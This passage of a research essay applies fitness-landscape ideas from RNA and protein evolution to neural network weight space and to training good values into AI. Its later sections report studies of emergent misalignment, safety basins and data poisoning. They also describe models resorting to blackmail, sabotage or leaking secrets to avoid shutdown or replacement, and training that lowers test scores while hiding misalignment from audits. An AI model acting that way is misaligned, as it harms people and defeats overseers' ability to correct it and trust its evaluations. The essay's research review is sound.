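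Weighting each component by its size gives the share of genotypes that are on peaks. Srivastava and colleagues tested both predictions on nine maps, using 1,000 random fitness assignments for each, and found both accurate. The grid-protein maps had many peaks, but these took up little of the space because the components most likely to be peaks were tiny. Components that border no other phenotype had two genotypes or fewer on average.

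Large components usually border many phenotypes, so they are rarely fitness peaks where a population gets stuck, and the few that are peaks tend to have high fitness. If fitness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, a peak that borders ε other phenotypes has an average fitness of (ε + 1)/(ε + 2), which is 0.67 for one neighbouring phenotype and 0.99 for 99.

Predicting whether a path reaches the very top is harder. Srivastava and colleagues derived an approximate minimum for a simplified map with n phenotypes, each in a single component that is equally likely to border any other. Navigability will be below δ if the average evolvability is less than about

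n[(δn)^(1/n) − 1]

For large n, this is close to the natural logarithm of δn. For navigability to reach 10%, components must border at least seven others on average with 10,000 phenotypes, and about 25 with a trillion. This requirement is surprisingly mild, but meeting it does not guarantee high navigability, because a high average number of paths can come from a few landscapes with very many paths and a majority with none. The two maps that fell clearly below the minimum did have low navigability.

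Assuming random fitness probably makes most of these landscapes harder to climb than real ones, because similar phenotypes often have similar fitness, which helps guide a search uphill. The difference is largest when a population has to find a path that is known to exist. In simulations with structures of natural RNAs 20 to 40 letters long, an uphill path to the target almost always existed, even with random fitness. But fast-mutating populations reached the target by such a path only about 30% of the time at length 20, and almost never at length 40. When fitness rose with similarity to the target, they reached it in every run that finished.

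The number of local peaks can also be a misleading guide to navigability. *Architecture-dependent Effects of Trade-offs on Evolutionary Navigability and Epistasis* (Chaturvedi, 2026) models development by passing binary genotypes through several layers of simple units. Among maps with 4,096 units per layer, those with eight layers had fewer local peaks than those with 32 but were less navigable. Navigability in these wide, shallow maps improved when two traits that tended to conflict were both rewarded, although the average uphill step was smaller. The conflict made little difference in most of the other designs.

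However, Chaturvedi's search allowed only steps that raised fitness, and most mutations in these maps leave fitness unchanged. The search therefore could not drift along neutral networks, which may partly explain the low figures. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat the absence of local traps as proof that a search will get far.

### Landscapes measured in the laboratory

All of these maps leave out much of what happens in a cell, and experiments can check them only over small regions. In one of the largest of these experiments, *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou and colleagues (2023) varied nine letters of an *E. coli* gene that encode three neighbouring amino acids in a protein antibiotics target. They measured nearly all of the 4⁹ = 262,144 possible combinations. Most had low fitness, but getting from one high peak to another took surprisingly few mutations.

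Landscapes of this type have many peaks but are still easy to climb. Searches that only go uphill in them end on high peaks more often than the number of low peaks would suggest. Srivastava and colleagues saw the same tendency in their simulated RNA landscapes. But Papkou and colleagues' experiment covers a very small space, in which no two genotypes differ by more than nine mutations, and the rest of the protein was already in place. The result therefore can't show how easily evolution would find the protein from a distant start.

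Smaller experiments show more obstacles. Weinreich and colleagues measured all 32 combinations of five mutations that together raise resistance to an antibiotic about 100,000-fold. Schaper and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that combinations with equal resistance formed several disconnected pieces. The resistance scale was coarse, and mutations outside the five might connect the pieces, so this is only weak evidence that they are really isolated. An experiment with too few dimensions will tend to show disconnected pieces even if they are connected in the full space.

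Another study that Schaper and colleagues cite compared an enzyme from *E. coli* with its counterpart in another bacterium. Both enzymes work, though they differ at 168 positions. When the researchers made the changes one at a time in the *E. coli* enzyme, 63 of them were harmful. Both enzymes evolved from a common ancestor, so many of the changes must have been safe only after others had happened.

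There is also direct evidence that neutral drift helps populations adapt. Hayden and colleagues let a population of ribozymes accumulate mutations that didn't affect its function. The population then adapted to a new environment much more readily, and the team traced the advantage to those mutations.

### Reaching the best score and reaching good values

A target can be reachable even if it takes up a tiny share of the space. The happiness specification with 500 free bytes takes up almost none of the space, but selection could assemble it byte by byte if each correct byte raised fitness. The small-target argument therefore needs a claim about the path to get from step 4, the tiny share, to step 5, the difficulty. A large region is also not guaranteed to be reachable. The yeast networks, for example, are enormously numerous but split into half a billion pieces. Someone who showed that good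 values take up a great many weight settings would still have to show that training can reach them.

The barriers may not carry over to AI. A step of gradient descent can change every weight at once, so it could in principle change both halves of a "base pair" together, but only if the loss decreased in that direction. If every small move towards the swap made the loss worse, gradient descent would tend to stay where it was, much as a population does. Researchers can test whether such barriers separate trained networks by examining the weights directly.

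Another limitation of navigability, which matters more for values than for molecules, is that it measures access to the fittest phenotype. For an AI, this is the behaviour that training scores highest. A navigable landscape helps if developers also want that behaviour. But if human raters score flattery slightly higher than honesty, the same abundance of uphill paths makes it easier for training to move from honesty to flattery, and every path back lowers the score at some point.

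## How large the regions are in a neural network's weights

Neural networks have hidden layers of units between their inputs and outputs. Reordering the units within a hidden layer doesn't change the function the network computes, as long as each unit keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 512 units has 512! possible orders, so nearly every setting of the weights has about 10¹¹⁶⁶ equivalents.

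That is far more than any count in the RNA or protein tables, but it has almost no effect on the small-target argument. Reordering the units multiplies the number of settings by 10¹¹⁶⁶ for networks with good and bad values alike. Only networks with two identical units gain less, and they take up no volume. Every share therefore stays the same, as it did when the lamp gained an unwired fourth switch.

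Networks have other redundancies of this kind. Many use units that pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Doubling the weights into such a unit and halving the weights out of it doesn't change the network's function. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) lists several more redundancies for transformers, such as rotating the coordinates in which layers pass information to one another. Changes like these can be arbitrarily small, so each function has infinitely many weight settings, and counting them can't show how large its region is.

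Redundancy changes the share of parameter space that each function occupies only if some functions have more redundancy than others. A function that needs 100 of the 512 units leaves many of the other units' weights free to vary, much as a simple biomorph leaves some of its genes unused. Finding out how much a particular trained network's weights can vary without changing its function requires measurement.

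### The volume around one trained network

Local volume is the share of weight space around a trained network in which behaviour stays nearly the same. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) presents a way to estimate it.

Scherlis and Belrose start from a trained network, the anchor, and compare its outputs with those of a nearby network. They use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ, and usually set the limit at 0.01 nats. For example, if the anchor gives two possible next words 50% each, a network that gives them 57% and 43% is about 0.01 nats away. The region contains every setting of the weights that a straight line from the anchor can reach without crossing the limit. Its share is the probability that the random weights at the start of training would already lie inside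 it.

To estimate the volume, the researchers pick a random direction, move away from the anchor until the divergence reaches the limit, and record the distance r. The area of a two-dimensional region is π times the average of r², and the volume of an n-dimensional region is proportional to the average of rⁿ. With 31 million weights, a distance that is 1% longer counts about 10^134,000 times as much, so the average depends almost entirely on the longest distance in the sample.

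Random directions rarely come close to the directions in which the region extends farthest, so the volume estimate is usually too small. Suppose a region in 1,000 dimensions extends 10 units along half of its axes and 0.1 along the other half. The long and short axes cancel out, so the region has the same volume as a ball of radius 1. But a random direction runs partly along the short axes, so it leaves the region after about 0.14 units. The estimate is then too small by a factor of about 10⁸⁵⁰.

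Scherlis and Belrose reduce this error by preconditioning. They bias the random directions towards those in which behaviour changes least, then correct for this bias. Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, already stores information that roughly identifies these directions. Large overestimates are extremely unlikely, since the chance of overestimating by 100 orders of magnitude is at most one in 10¹⁰⁰. So when two methods disagree, the higher figure is almost certainly better, but nobody knows how far even the best estimates fall short.

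For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, the estimated share is one in 10^(3.6 × 10⁸). In bits, that is

3.6 × 10⁸ × log₂ 10 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁹

or about 1.2 billion. Scherlis and Belrose compare it to guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row. It comes to about 39 bits per weight, although a computer can store each weight in 32 bits or fewer. The excess may come from the underestimate, or from training having moved the weights to values that the random start rarely produces.

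The region's volume also grew roughly in proportion to the limit on behaviour raised to the power n/2, so a limit 100 times looser would make the region about 10^31,000,000 times larger. Even that would only lower the exponent from 360 million to about 330 million.

Training routinely reaches regions this small. A second run from a different random start would probably end in another region, so training does not hit a region chosen in advance. But the result shows that a tiny share under random weights is no reason to expect training to fail. Arbital's imagined 1,000-byte specification has a far larger share, 2⁻⁸⁰⁰⁰. Pythia's training succeeds because billions of words of text supply the information it needs to predict text. Local volume doesn't determine whether an AI's training supplies the information that separates good values from bad ones.

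### Whether the larger regions are the better ones

Scherlis and Belrose also compared a normal image classifier with a "poisoned" one, which, following Goldstein and colleagues, they had rewarded for failing on some extra images. The poisoned network did worse on new images and ended training with the smaller local volume. The difference in volume was visible even when they measured behaviour only on clean training images, where the two networks were indistinguishable. They hope that such measurements might eventually help to detect hidden behaviour such as scheming. For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume, because volume shrinks as a network learns and the extra reward was slowing its learning.

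The result fits the volume hypothesis. On this view, the settings that fit the training data and also work on new data take up much more room than those that fit the data and fail elsewhere, and training finds the good ones mainly for that reason. The simplest version has training pick settings strictly in proportion to their volume, which is what the formula G / (G + B) assumed. Scherlis and Belrose think this is probably false for real networks. For two regions A and B that both fit the data, they split the odds into two factors:

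P(A) / P(B) = (volume of A / volume of B) × (density in A / density in B)

Density here means how much more likely training is to end at a typical point in the region than the random start is to land there. If region A is 1,000 times larger than region B but training favours B's points over A's by 10,000 to one, training ends in B ten times as often. A weaker form of the hypothesis is only that the volume ratio exceeds the density ratio.

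Peleg and Hein (2024) tested the hypothesis by drawing random weights until some fit the training data, which had at most 32 examples. The resulting networks did worse on new examples than trained networks did. Yang and colleagues estimated the volumes with much more data and found that, in many models, networks that did about as well as trained ones or better took up most of the volume. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained the disagreement. They used networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, with 30, 300 or 600 training images. They explored the weight settings with a random walk biased against combinations of training and test accuracy that it had already visited often, and used the strength of the bias to estimate how many settings produced each combination. The advantage of gradient descent over random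 drawing generally shrank as the number of training images grew.

This supports the hypothesis for larger datasets, but only in small networks with about 76,000 to 152,000 weights. The network's design probably matters too. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (Alexander, Ran-Milo and Slutzky, 2025) proves for a simplified kind of network that random drawing generalises worse as the network gets wider and better as it gets deeper.

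The networks in a large region can also generalise poorly. In *Sharp Minima Can Generalize*, Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) trained networks on between 60 and 60,000 images of handwritten digits. A network trained on all 60,000 recognised 97.7% of new digits, while one trained on only 60 recognised 67.5%. The better network also fits the 60 images, so training on them could in principle have found it, but it never did, because in the 60-image task the better network sits in a far smaller region of low loss. Adding images shrank nearly all the regions, but the large, poor ones shrank faster, until the better network's region was the largest left.

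Most small regions still contain networks that do poorly on new data. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training data, even a few percent led to networks in noticeably smaller regions. In a task on modular arithmetic (sums that wrap around, like hours on a clock), ten times as much training hardly changed the training loss, but test accuracy rose greatly while the volume steadily fell. The method for measuring volume has known flaws, though Fan and colleagues argue that the differences between digit-recognising networks are too large for these flaws to explain. In two of the tasks, training did not always end in the largest region measured.

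If values behave like digits, a crude imitation of honesty could occupy more volume than honesty itself until someone added examples that the imitation gets wrong.

### Paths between trained networks

Local volume covers only what a straight line from one network can reach, so it can't show whether separately trained networks belong to one large region or to many small ones. In 2018, teams led by Garipov and Draxler found curved paths between trained networks along which the loss stayed low, as *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) recounts. Later work extended the finding, and *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) describes independently trained networks as rarely isolated. Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked, because the 2018 result for a large image classifier joined two networks that had started from the same pretrained model, according to *Connecting Independently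 Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025).

The loss usually rises along a straight line between the weights of two separately trained networks, forming a barrier. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) defines the barrier's height as the largest amount by which the loss exceeds a linear interpolation between its values at the two ends. Two networks can have a barrier between them just because their units are in a different order. Take a network with two ReLU units, which output zero when their input is negative. One unit has an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, and the other has −1 for both, so the network's output always equals its input. Swapping the units gives a second network that computes the same function, but halfway between the two networks every weight is zero, so the output is always zero.

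Loss sometimes stays low along the straight line between two trained networks. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) lists two cases where this happens, when the networks share the early part of their training and when their units are first lined up. Li and Shen took the second approach much further by adjusting both networks, without changing either one's function, to make the loss along the line as low as possible. The barrier, or rise in loss along the line, almost disappeared for language models with 160 million weights, but a small one remained for models with billions. A large image classifier kept more than 69% accuracy along the whole line.

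Much of the apparent separation between trained networks therefore comes from the arbitrary order of their units. Base-pairing rules break up the neutral sets of RNA, but nothing comparable seems to separate trained networks, at least in the models researchers have tested.

A path of low loss guarantees only that every network along it scores well on the examples used to measure the loss. For example, networks with almost the same training loss on the modular arithmetic task can differ greatly in their accuracy on new sums. If honest and flattering networks score equally well on the measured examples, a connected region may contain both.

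### Searching at random near a pretrained model

Developers rarely train a language model's values from random weights. They first pretrain it to predict a vast amount of text, and then adjust the result. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, asked how often a random change to a pretrained model's weights makes it better at a task. They define solution density as

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

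Here θ is the list of pretrained weights, s is the score on the task, m is the required improvement, and ε is random noise added to every weight, with a standard deviation of 0.005.

Gan and Isola measured this for Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. On school mathematics problems, none of the altered versions of the smallest model matched the original's score, but 64% of the altered versions of the largest did. On a number puzzle called Countdown, the share rose from 8% to 60%. They say small models are in a "needle in a haystack" regime, where good solutions are too rare to find by guessing, and they call the surroundings of a large model a "thicket" of solutions.

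Part of that rise may only show that larger models tolerate noise better. If the noise made no difference, about half of the altered models would match the original by chance. The share that improved by five percentage points also rose with size, which is harder to attribute to chance. The standard was also higher for larger models, because each altered model had to match the score of its own original.

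Gan and Isola then used random guessing as a training method. They made up to 5,000 randomly altered copies of a model, tested each on 200 examples, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by vote. This mostly matched or beat standard methods that used the same amount of training computation. Some of the gain was superficial. On the school mathematics problems, a model with 3 billion weights gained 19 percentage points from putting already correct answers in the right format and 12 from solving problems it had previously got wrong.

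The weight changes that helped most with one task tended to hurt performance on others, more so in larger models. So even if a large share of changes helps with each of several tasks, the share that helps with all of them at once may be small. The same problem arises with values if honesty, kindness and respect for people's freedom each require a different change to the weights.

### Whether the thicket is in the weights

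Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (*Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, 2026) got most of the same gains without changing the weights. At each step, a language model scores every possible next word or part of a word. For each copy of the model, Dufour and colleagues added a different fixed set of random numbers to these scores. They then selected the best copies and combined their answers by vote, as Gan and Isola had done.

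On a set of competition mathematics problems, this raised one model's accuracy from 63.3% to 81.3% with 1,000 guesses. Changing all the weights at random gave 74.7% with 1,000 guesses and 80.7% with 5,000. Sampling many answers from the unaltered model and taking a vote gave 77.7%. In a larger comparison with 5,000 guesses each, the two methods were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 combinations of model and task.

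The success of random guessing is poor evidence that there are experts near the pretrained weights, because varied answers, selection and voting can explain most of that success. Dufour and colleagues do not claim that the region around a pretrained model has no useful structure, and they tested language models only up to 7 billion weights, below the sizes with the highest densities. They also do not explain why so many altered copies of the largest models do at least as well as the original without any voting.

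Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models*, offer an explanation of where the experts come from. They studied 18 language models and found that they could adapt a model to a task by adding one list of numbers, the same for every input, to the signals at each layer. Over 17 tasks, this "shift" raised average accuracy from 62.0% to 74.6%, as much as a standard method that trains far more numbers. They infer that the model already had the ability and that the shift only switches it on.

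They then measured how precise the shift had to be for nine simple behaviours, such as answering in French, writing in bullet points or copying the input. Typically, half the effect survived when they made the shift 1.86 times as strong, weakened it to 0.61 times its strength, or turned it by 50 degrees. The regions were also connected. On a straight line between two shifts trained separately for the same behaviour, the weakest point typically kept 99% of the effect.

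Gröger and colleagues compared these widths with the results of a random search like Gan and Isola's. They kept the 20 best of 300 altered models at each noise level and counted one as an expert if it still improved clearly on new examples, with no voting. On the school mathematics problems, 20% of the selected models were experts on average. On the nine behaviours, only 1.3% were, and finding any at all depended on how wide the region was:

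| Width of the region | Pairs of model and behaviour with at least one expert |
|---|---|
| Narrowest quarter | 0% |
| Second quarter | 3% |
| Third quarter | 10% |
| Widest quarter | 17% |

The search found no expert in any of the 18 models for answering in French, talking like a pirate or acting as a grumpy critic, the three behaviours with the narrowest regions. The correlation between width and experts is fairly weak, at 0.43 in the eight models where the search found any experts. The widths also measure shifts in a model's internal signals, which are only indirectly related to changes in its weights.

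A thicket for mathematics therefore does not imply a thicket for every behaviour, and a way of talking is arguably more like a value than arithmetic skill is. But the three narrow behaviours were easy to train. For a group of four behaviours that included them, a shift trained on only eight examples had on average 59% of the effect of one trained on 80.

Random search and training differ so much because of the number of dimensions. In 2,000 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost at right angles to any given one, so the chance that a random direction falls within the 50-degree tolerance of the right one is less than one in 10²³⁰. Training can find it with eight examples because they provide information about which direction to move in. This is good evidence for MacAskill's point about aim, though only for behaviours that the model can already produce and that the examples clearly display.

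### One target from two starting points

Gan and Isola also tried their search on models that had not been pretrained. With 3,000 guesses, accuracy on the Countdown puzzle stayed near zero at every model size. From pretrained weights, the same search began to work well at about 1.5 billion weights. The puzzle and the network design were the same in both cases, so the share of settings that can solve a task depends heavily on where the sampling starts. Around random weights, that share is too small for 3,000 guesses to find such a setting, but around a large pretrained model it can be more than half.

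The functions a model can reach through small changes to its weights depend on what it learned in pretraining. Gan and Isola showed this with a small network that continues curves. Before any training, random changes to its weights hardly altered its predictions. After training on waves, straight lines and several other shapes, random changes produced many different continuations, some close to a chosen test line. After training on straight lines alone, the network already continued the test line almost perfectly, and random changes added little.

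Gröger and colleagues followed one language model, OLMo-2, through its training. After 9 billion words and word fragments, a constant shift could make the model answer in 7 or 8 of 42 non-Latin scripts. After 105 billion, a shift worked for 38 to 41 of them. For ten other behaviours, they measured what share of a plane through several trained shifts produced the behaviour. The average share rose from 13% partway through pretraining to 40% at its end, and to about 80% after further training to follow instructions.

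The claim in step 4 of the small-target argument, that good values take up a tiny share, therefore has to be assessed separately at each stage of training. The share may well be negligible under random weights, but pretraining supplies most of the information before anyone starts to train a model's values. Pretraining on human text also brings unwanted behaviour closer. A little further training can produce a grumpy critic as well as a polite assistant, since both are common in human writing. The relevant ratio of G to B is therefore the one near the pretrained model, where the text has made other behaviour easy to reach as well as good values.

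## Whether value-like traits hold broad regions, and what matching behaviour leaves open

Researchers have measured how much of the parameter space around a pretrained model produces refusal of harmful requests, a trait that developers train into most chat models after pretraining. They have not yet measured this for the more complex traits of honesty or kindness.

### How far a model can move and still refuse

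Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, made random changes to the weights of four open chat models and checked how often the altered copies still refused. The models were LLaMA2-7B-chat, LLaMA3-8B-instruct, Mistral-7B-instruct and Vicuna-7B, with 7 or 8 billion weights each. The team drew a random direction d, scaled it so that its length in each layer matched the length of that layer's weights, and tested copies with the weights

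θ + αd

where θ is the original list of weights. At α = 0.1, for example, the noise in each layer is a tenth as large as the weights. Each copy received 80 requests from AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. An answer counted as a refusal if it contained certain keywords.

Near the original weights, all four models refused about as often as they did without noise. Beyond a certain distance, refusal collapsed almost in a single step. Peng and colleagues call the region within that distance a "safety basin". The models' general ability instead peaked at the original weights and declined gradually as the noise grew.

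The models' basins differed in width and depth, although the unaltered models seemed about equally safe. None of them complied with more than 2.5% of a larger set of 520 requests. The team's VISAGE score, which has a maximum of 100, averages how safe the altered copies are. LLaMA3 scored highest, LLaMA2 second and Vicuna lowest, although LLaMA2 had complied least often before any change to its weights.

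Counting keywords is a crude way to detect refusals. A version of LLaMA2 without safety training seemed to refuse some requests because it repeated its system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a conversation), which contained some of the keywords. However, the basin also appeared with other measures and other sets of requests. The altered models still wrote fluent text beyond the basin's edge, so the collapse did not happen just because broken models produced nonsense without the keywords.

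Refusal is also a very coarse phenotype. A model can refuse because it cares about the people who might get hurt, because it has learned to apologise in response to certain words, or because it refuses nearly everything. All these models count as the same, much as RNA molecules with different loose ends count as one coarse shape. The width of the refusal basin is therefore probably poor evidence of the width of a more exacting trait, such as being honest when a lie would please the user.

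Some failures occupied a much smaller region of parameter space than refusal did. Other researchers had written prompts that tricked LLaMA2 or Vicuna into complying. Peng and colleagues found that these prompts worked far less often on slightly altered copies of the models.

### Wide in most directions, narrow in a few

Stepping in a random direction is a poor way to find a nearby edge. Peng and colleagues note that two random directions in n dimensions typically have a cosine similarity of about √(2/(πn)), where 1 means parallel and 0 means at right angles. With 7 billion weights, this is about 0.00001, so a random step half as long as the weight vector moves only about 1/200,000 of that vector's length along any direction chosen beforehand. If refusal collapsed after a tiny step in one particular direction, a random test would almost certainly miss it.

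Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtracted the weights of a model without safety training from those of its safety-trained version to find the direction in which safety training had moved the model. The model stayed safe over a long distance along this direction, but only a short distance along directions that lead towards harmful behaviour. They call the region where the model stays safe a "narrow safety basin".

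The danger must lie in a small minority of the directions at right angles to the safety-training direction. Yang and colleagues' conclusion that it lies in moving at right angles in general seems too broad, because their random directions were also almost at right angles to the safety-training direction (average cosine similarity 0.0085, compared with 0.0006 for the harmful directions), and Peng's team found that models tolerate a good deal of random change. Even so, when Yang and colleagues penalised movement away from the safety-training direction during further training, the average rate of harmful answers afterwards was 4.1%, compared with 21.5% without the penalty, and accuracy on the new task did not suffer.

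Further training can narrow the region or move a model out of it, even when the examples are harmless. In one test in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a model's VISAGE score fell from 78.5 to 57.0.

The working region of the fly model had a similar shape. Mutations are random, so having a few narrow directions does limited harm to a fly. But training moves a network in whichever direction lowers the loss, which can be a narrow one.

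### A bad trait with the broader region

Fine-tuning a language model on harmful examples from one domain can make it behave badly in many others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. A model trained to give bad medical advice may, for example, start praising tyrants. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, report that experts failed to predict this in a pre-registered survey.

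A model trained on bad medical answers could learn at least two dispositions that fit them. It could give bad advice about medicine and otherwise behave as before, or it could become harmful in general. In the team's experiments, ordinary training produced the general disposition. The model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. To get the narrow disposition, the researchers had to add a penalty for any change in the model's answers on other subjects, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

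The team compared the efficiency of the two solutions, meaning how low a loss each achieves for a given size of change to the model. They scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss at each size. The general solution usually needed a smaller change, and it had the lower loss even when both were at their best size.

They also compared stability, meaning how well each solution withstands noise. They replaced a learned change x with

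x′ = √(1 − ε²) x + εy

where y is noise at right angles to x. At ε = 0.6, for instance, 80% of the original change remains and the rest is noise. The narrow solution's loss rose faster as the noise increased. This held in three set-ups, the smallest of which added a single list of numbers to the signals in one layer. When the researchers took the penalty away and continued training, the narrow model turned into a generally misaligned one.

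A broad region can therefore belong to a bad trait. In the formula G / (G + B), these results concern two parts of B, and the worse part is easier to reach and to stay in. But the results come from small additions to a model, and the space of all its weights might look different.

The team has suggested one reason why the general solution fits better, but had not tested it. A narrowly harmful model has to recognise when a question is medical, and the standard loss punishes rare mistakes heavily. The loss for each word is −ln p, where p is the probability that the model gave to the correct word. Suppose a generally harmful model always gives the expected word a probability of 50%, for a loss of 0.69. A narrow model gives it 55% in 19 cases out of 20, but fails to recognise the twentieth question as medical and gives it 0.1%. Its average loss is

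0.95 × 0.60 + 0.05 × 6.91 ≈ 0.91

so it does worse overall despite doing better in most cases. The weak point is that a modern language model should have little trouble recognising a medical question.

Alternatively, the data may have favoured the general solution. A different language model had written the medical answers under an instruction to be subtly harmful, so "be harmful" may be the shortest description of them. That can't be the whole explanation, because *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) also reports broad misalignment after training on chemistry answers that people had written. Answers that readers had voted down had a larger effect, but even the top-rated answers caused some misalignment. Part of what looks like a new bad disposition may therefore be earlier safety training wearing off.

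Zhang and colleagues also looked for a solution that fits the harmful examples without spoiling behaviour elsewhere. They trained one model on risky financial advice with several step-size schedules, hoping that some runs would end up in a different part of parameter space. Once they had collected enough answers, no run behaved clearly better than another with the same training loss. The medical experiments show that a narrow solution can exist, so changing the step sizes was probably not enough to reach one.

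### How robust the finding is

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, doubt that the phenomenon is as robust as earlier work suggested. They trained one model with 14 billion weights on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At regular intervals, they judged 50 answers to each of eight harmless questions.

Training on risky advice misaligned the model, as in earlier studies. Training on only 40 examples of safe advice then removed almost all of the misalignment, and a second round of risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team matched their lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and risky advice could misalign the corrected model again. An abrupt turn in the weights that an earlier study had linked to the start of misalignment also did not consistently track the model's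 behaviour.

These results cast more doubt on claims about how easily the trait appears and disappears than on whether it exists. They don't test whether the general solution is more stable than the narrow one, and they come from one model and mainly one set of data. They do show how easily a researcher can mistake the effect of one difference between training sets for that of another. The examples differed in both safety and length, and the first experiment didn't separate the effects of the two.

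Emergent misalignment, if it holds up, is also evidence about whether the parts of human values are separate requirements. Soligo and colleagues found that training on different harmful datasets led to the same internal representation of misalignment, and that they could control the behaviour using this representation. Many kinds of bad conduct therefore seem to share a cause inside the model, just as the rows of stripes in the fly embryo share one, and the many kinds of good conduct may too.

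### Differences that familiar conditions hide

Refusal and medical advice are phenotypes that someone chose to measure, and a neutral set is neutral only with respect to the phenotype measured. The fruit flies in the breeding experiment all had three light receptors until a disturbance revealed hidden genetic differences among them, which biologists call cryptic genetic variation.

A shortage of the protein Hsp90, which helps other proteins to fold, can expose hidden variation in fruit flies, zebrafish and plants. In the ribozyme experiment by Hayden, Ferrada and Wagner (2011), a new chemical environment exposed it, and ribozymes that had performed alike on the old task differed on the new one. According to *Using genomics to characterize evolutionary potential for conservation of wild populations*, populations with a lot of hidden variation adapted to the new environment six times faster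 than those with little.

The same thing happens with proteins inside living cells. *Synthetic Approaches as Empirical Tools for Testing Evolutionary Theory* describes an experiment in which researchers let mutations build up in a gene for a fluorescent protein in *E. coli*, as long as the protein still worked. They then selected for a change from yellow to green, and the hidden mutations helped the populations adapt.

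Even a genotype's initial performance in a new task may not predict how well it can perform after further evolution. In *Cryptic genetic variation shapes the adaptive evolutionary potential of enzymes*, Baier, Hong and colleagues (2019) took four related enzymes that break down antibiotics and evolved each towards a new function. One started with low fitness in the new function but finished significantly higher than the others.

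### Why robust phenotypes have more hidden variety

*Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* recounts how Andreas Wagner used the RNA map in 2008 to reconcile robustness with evolvability. The two rise together for a whole phenotype, even though they trade off for a single genotype, where few mutations can produce anything new if most change nothing.

A chain of 100 letters has 300 single-letter mutants. If 30% of them keep the structure, 210 have a different one. If only 10% keep it, 270 have a different one, so the less robust sequence has more new structures within one mutation. But a population can drift from the robust sequence to any of 90 neighbours without losing its structure, compared with 30 for the less robust sequence, and each neighbour has 300 mutants. Greenbury and colleagues suggest a geometric explanation, in which a more robust phenotype spreads further through genotype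 space, so it has a larger surface and borders more other phenotypes.

Selection can move a population away from the robust part of the space. Hayden, Weikert and Wagner (2012), in *Directional Selection Causes Decanalization in a Group I Ribozyme*, measured the robustness of a population of RNA enzymes while selecting it towards a new optimum. The population became less robust, mainly because one genotype that tolerated mutations poorly took over. So strong selection for performance can favour a variant with a narrower region, even when more robust variants exist.

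For a language model, the familiar environment is the situations that training and testing cover. If a great many weight settings behave well there, further training can move a model a long way among them without changing any test result, while its behaviour in other situations may change a good deal. This is an analogy rather than a measurement, but experiments on language models have produced clear cases of models with the same training that behave differently in unfamiliar situations, and of good test results that don't carry over to those situations.

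### One set of examples, two values

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) constructed a simple case using two copies of a pretrained model with 8 billion weights. They trained one copy on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by a concern for affordability, and the other on documents that explained the same preferences by a fondness for American culture. They then trained both copies on the same conversations, in which an assistant preferred, for example, cream cheese to Brie.

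The copies then applied different values to subjects the conversations had not mentioned. The first preferred cheaper items in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations about cheese could not alone have determined which value a model would learn. The documents had a weaker effect alone than with the conversations, so the conversations strengthened whichever value the documents had introduced.

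Developers could use this. Li and colleagues wrote a document on how an AI should think about its replacement, trained models on material discussing that document, and then trained them on ordinary conversations. They tested the models as email agents at a fictional company, where a model could harm people or leak secrets to avoid being replaced. The rate of harmful actions fell from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on conversations with written-out reasoning, but not on the explanatory material, lowered the rates only to 48% and 14%. But for one of the two models, that gap closed when the researchers used far more conversations.

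### Passing the test without passing the audit

Anthropic met the same problem with its own models. Its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional dilemmas, often to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, compared ways to train this behaviour out of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured how often it took the harmful option in three such tests, with training sets measured in tokens (words or parts of words):

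| Training material | Tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with its ethical reasons | 29 million | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to people who face a dilemma | 3 million | About 1% |

The first three training sets consisted of scenarios much like the tests. Training on them lowered the test scores, but this kind of training did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits that covered other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider it risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

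The advice conversations were quite different from the tests, because a person rather than the AI faced the dilemma and the AI only had to talk about it. Yet they worked as well as the largest set of test-like scenarios while using about a twenty-eighth as much material, and the resulting model had the best overall score on the audits. These results depended heavily on the quality of the advice. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

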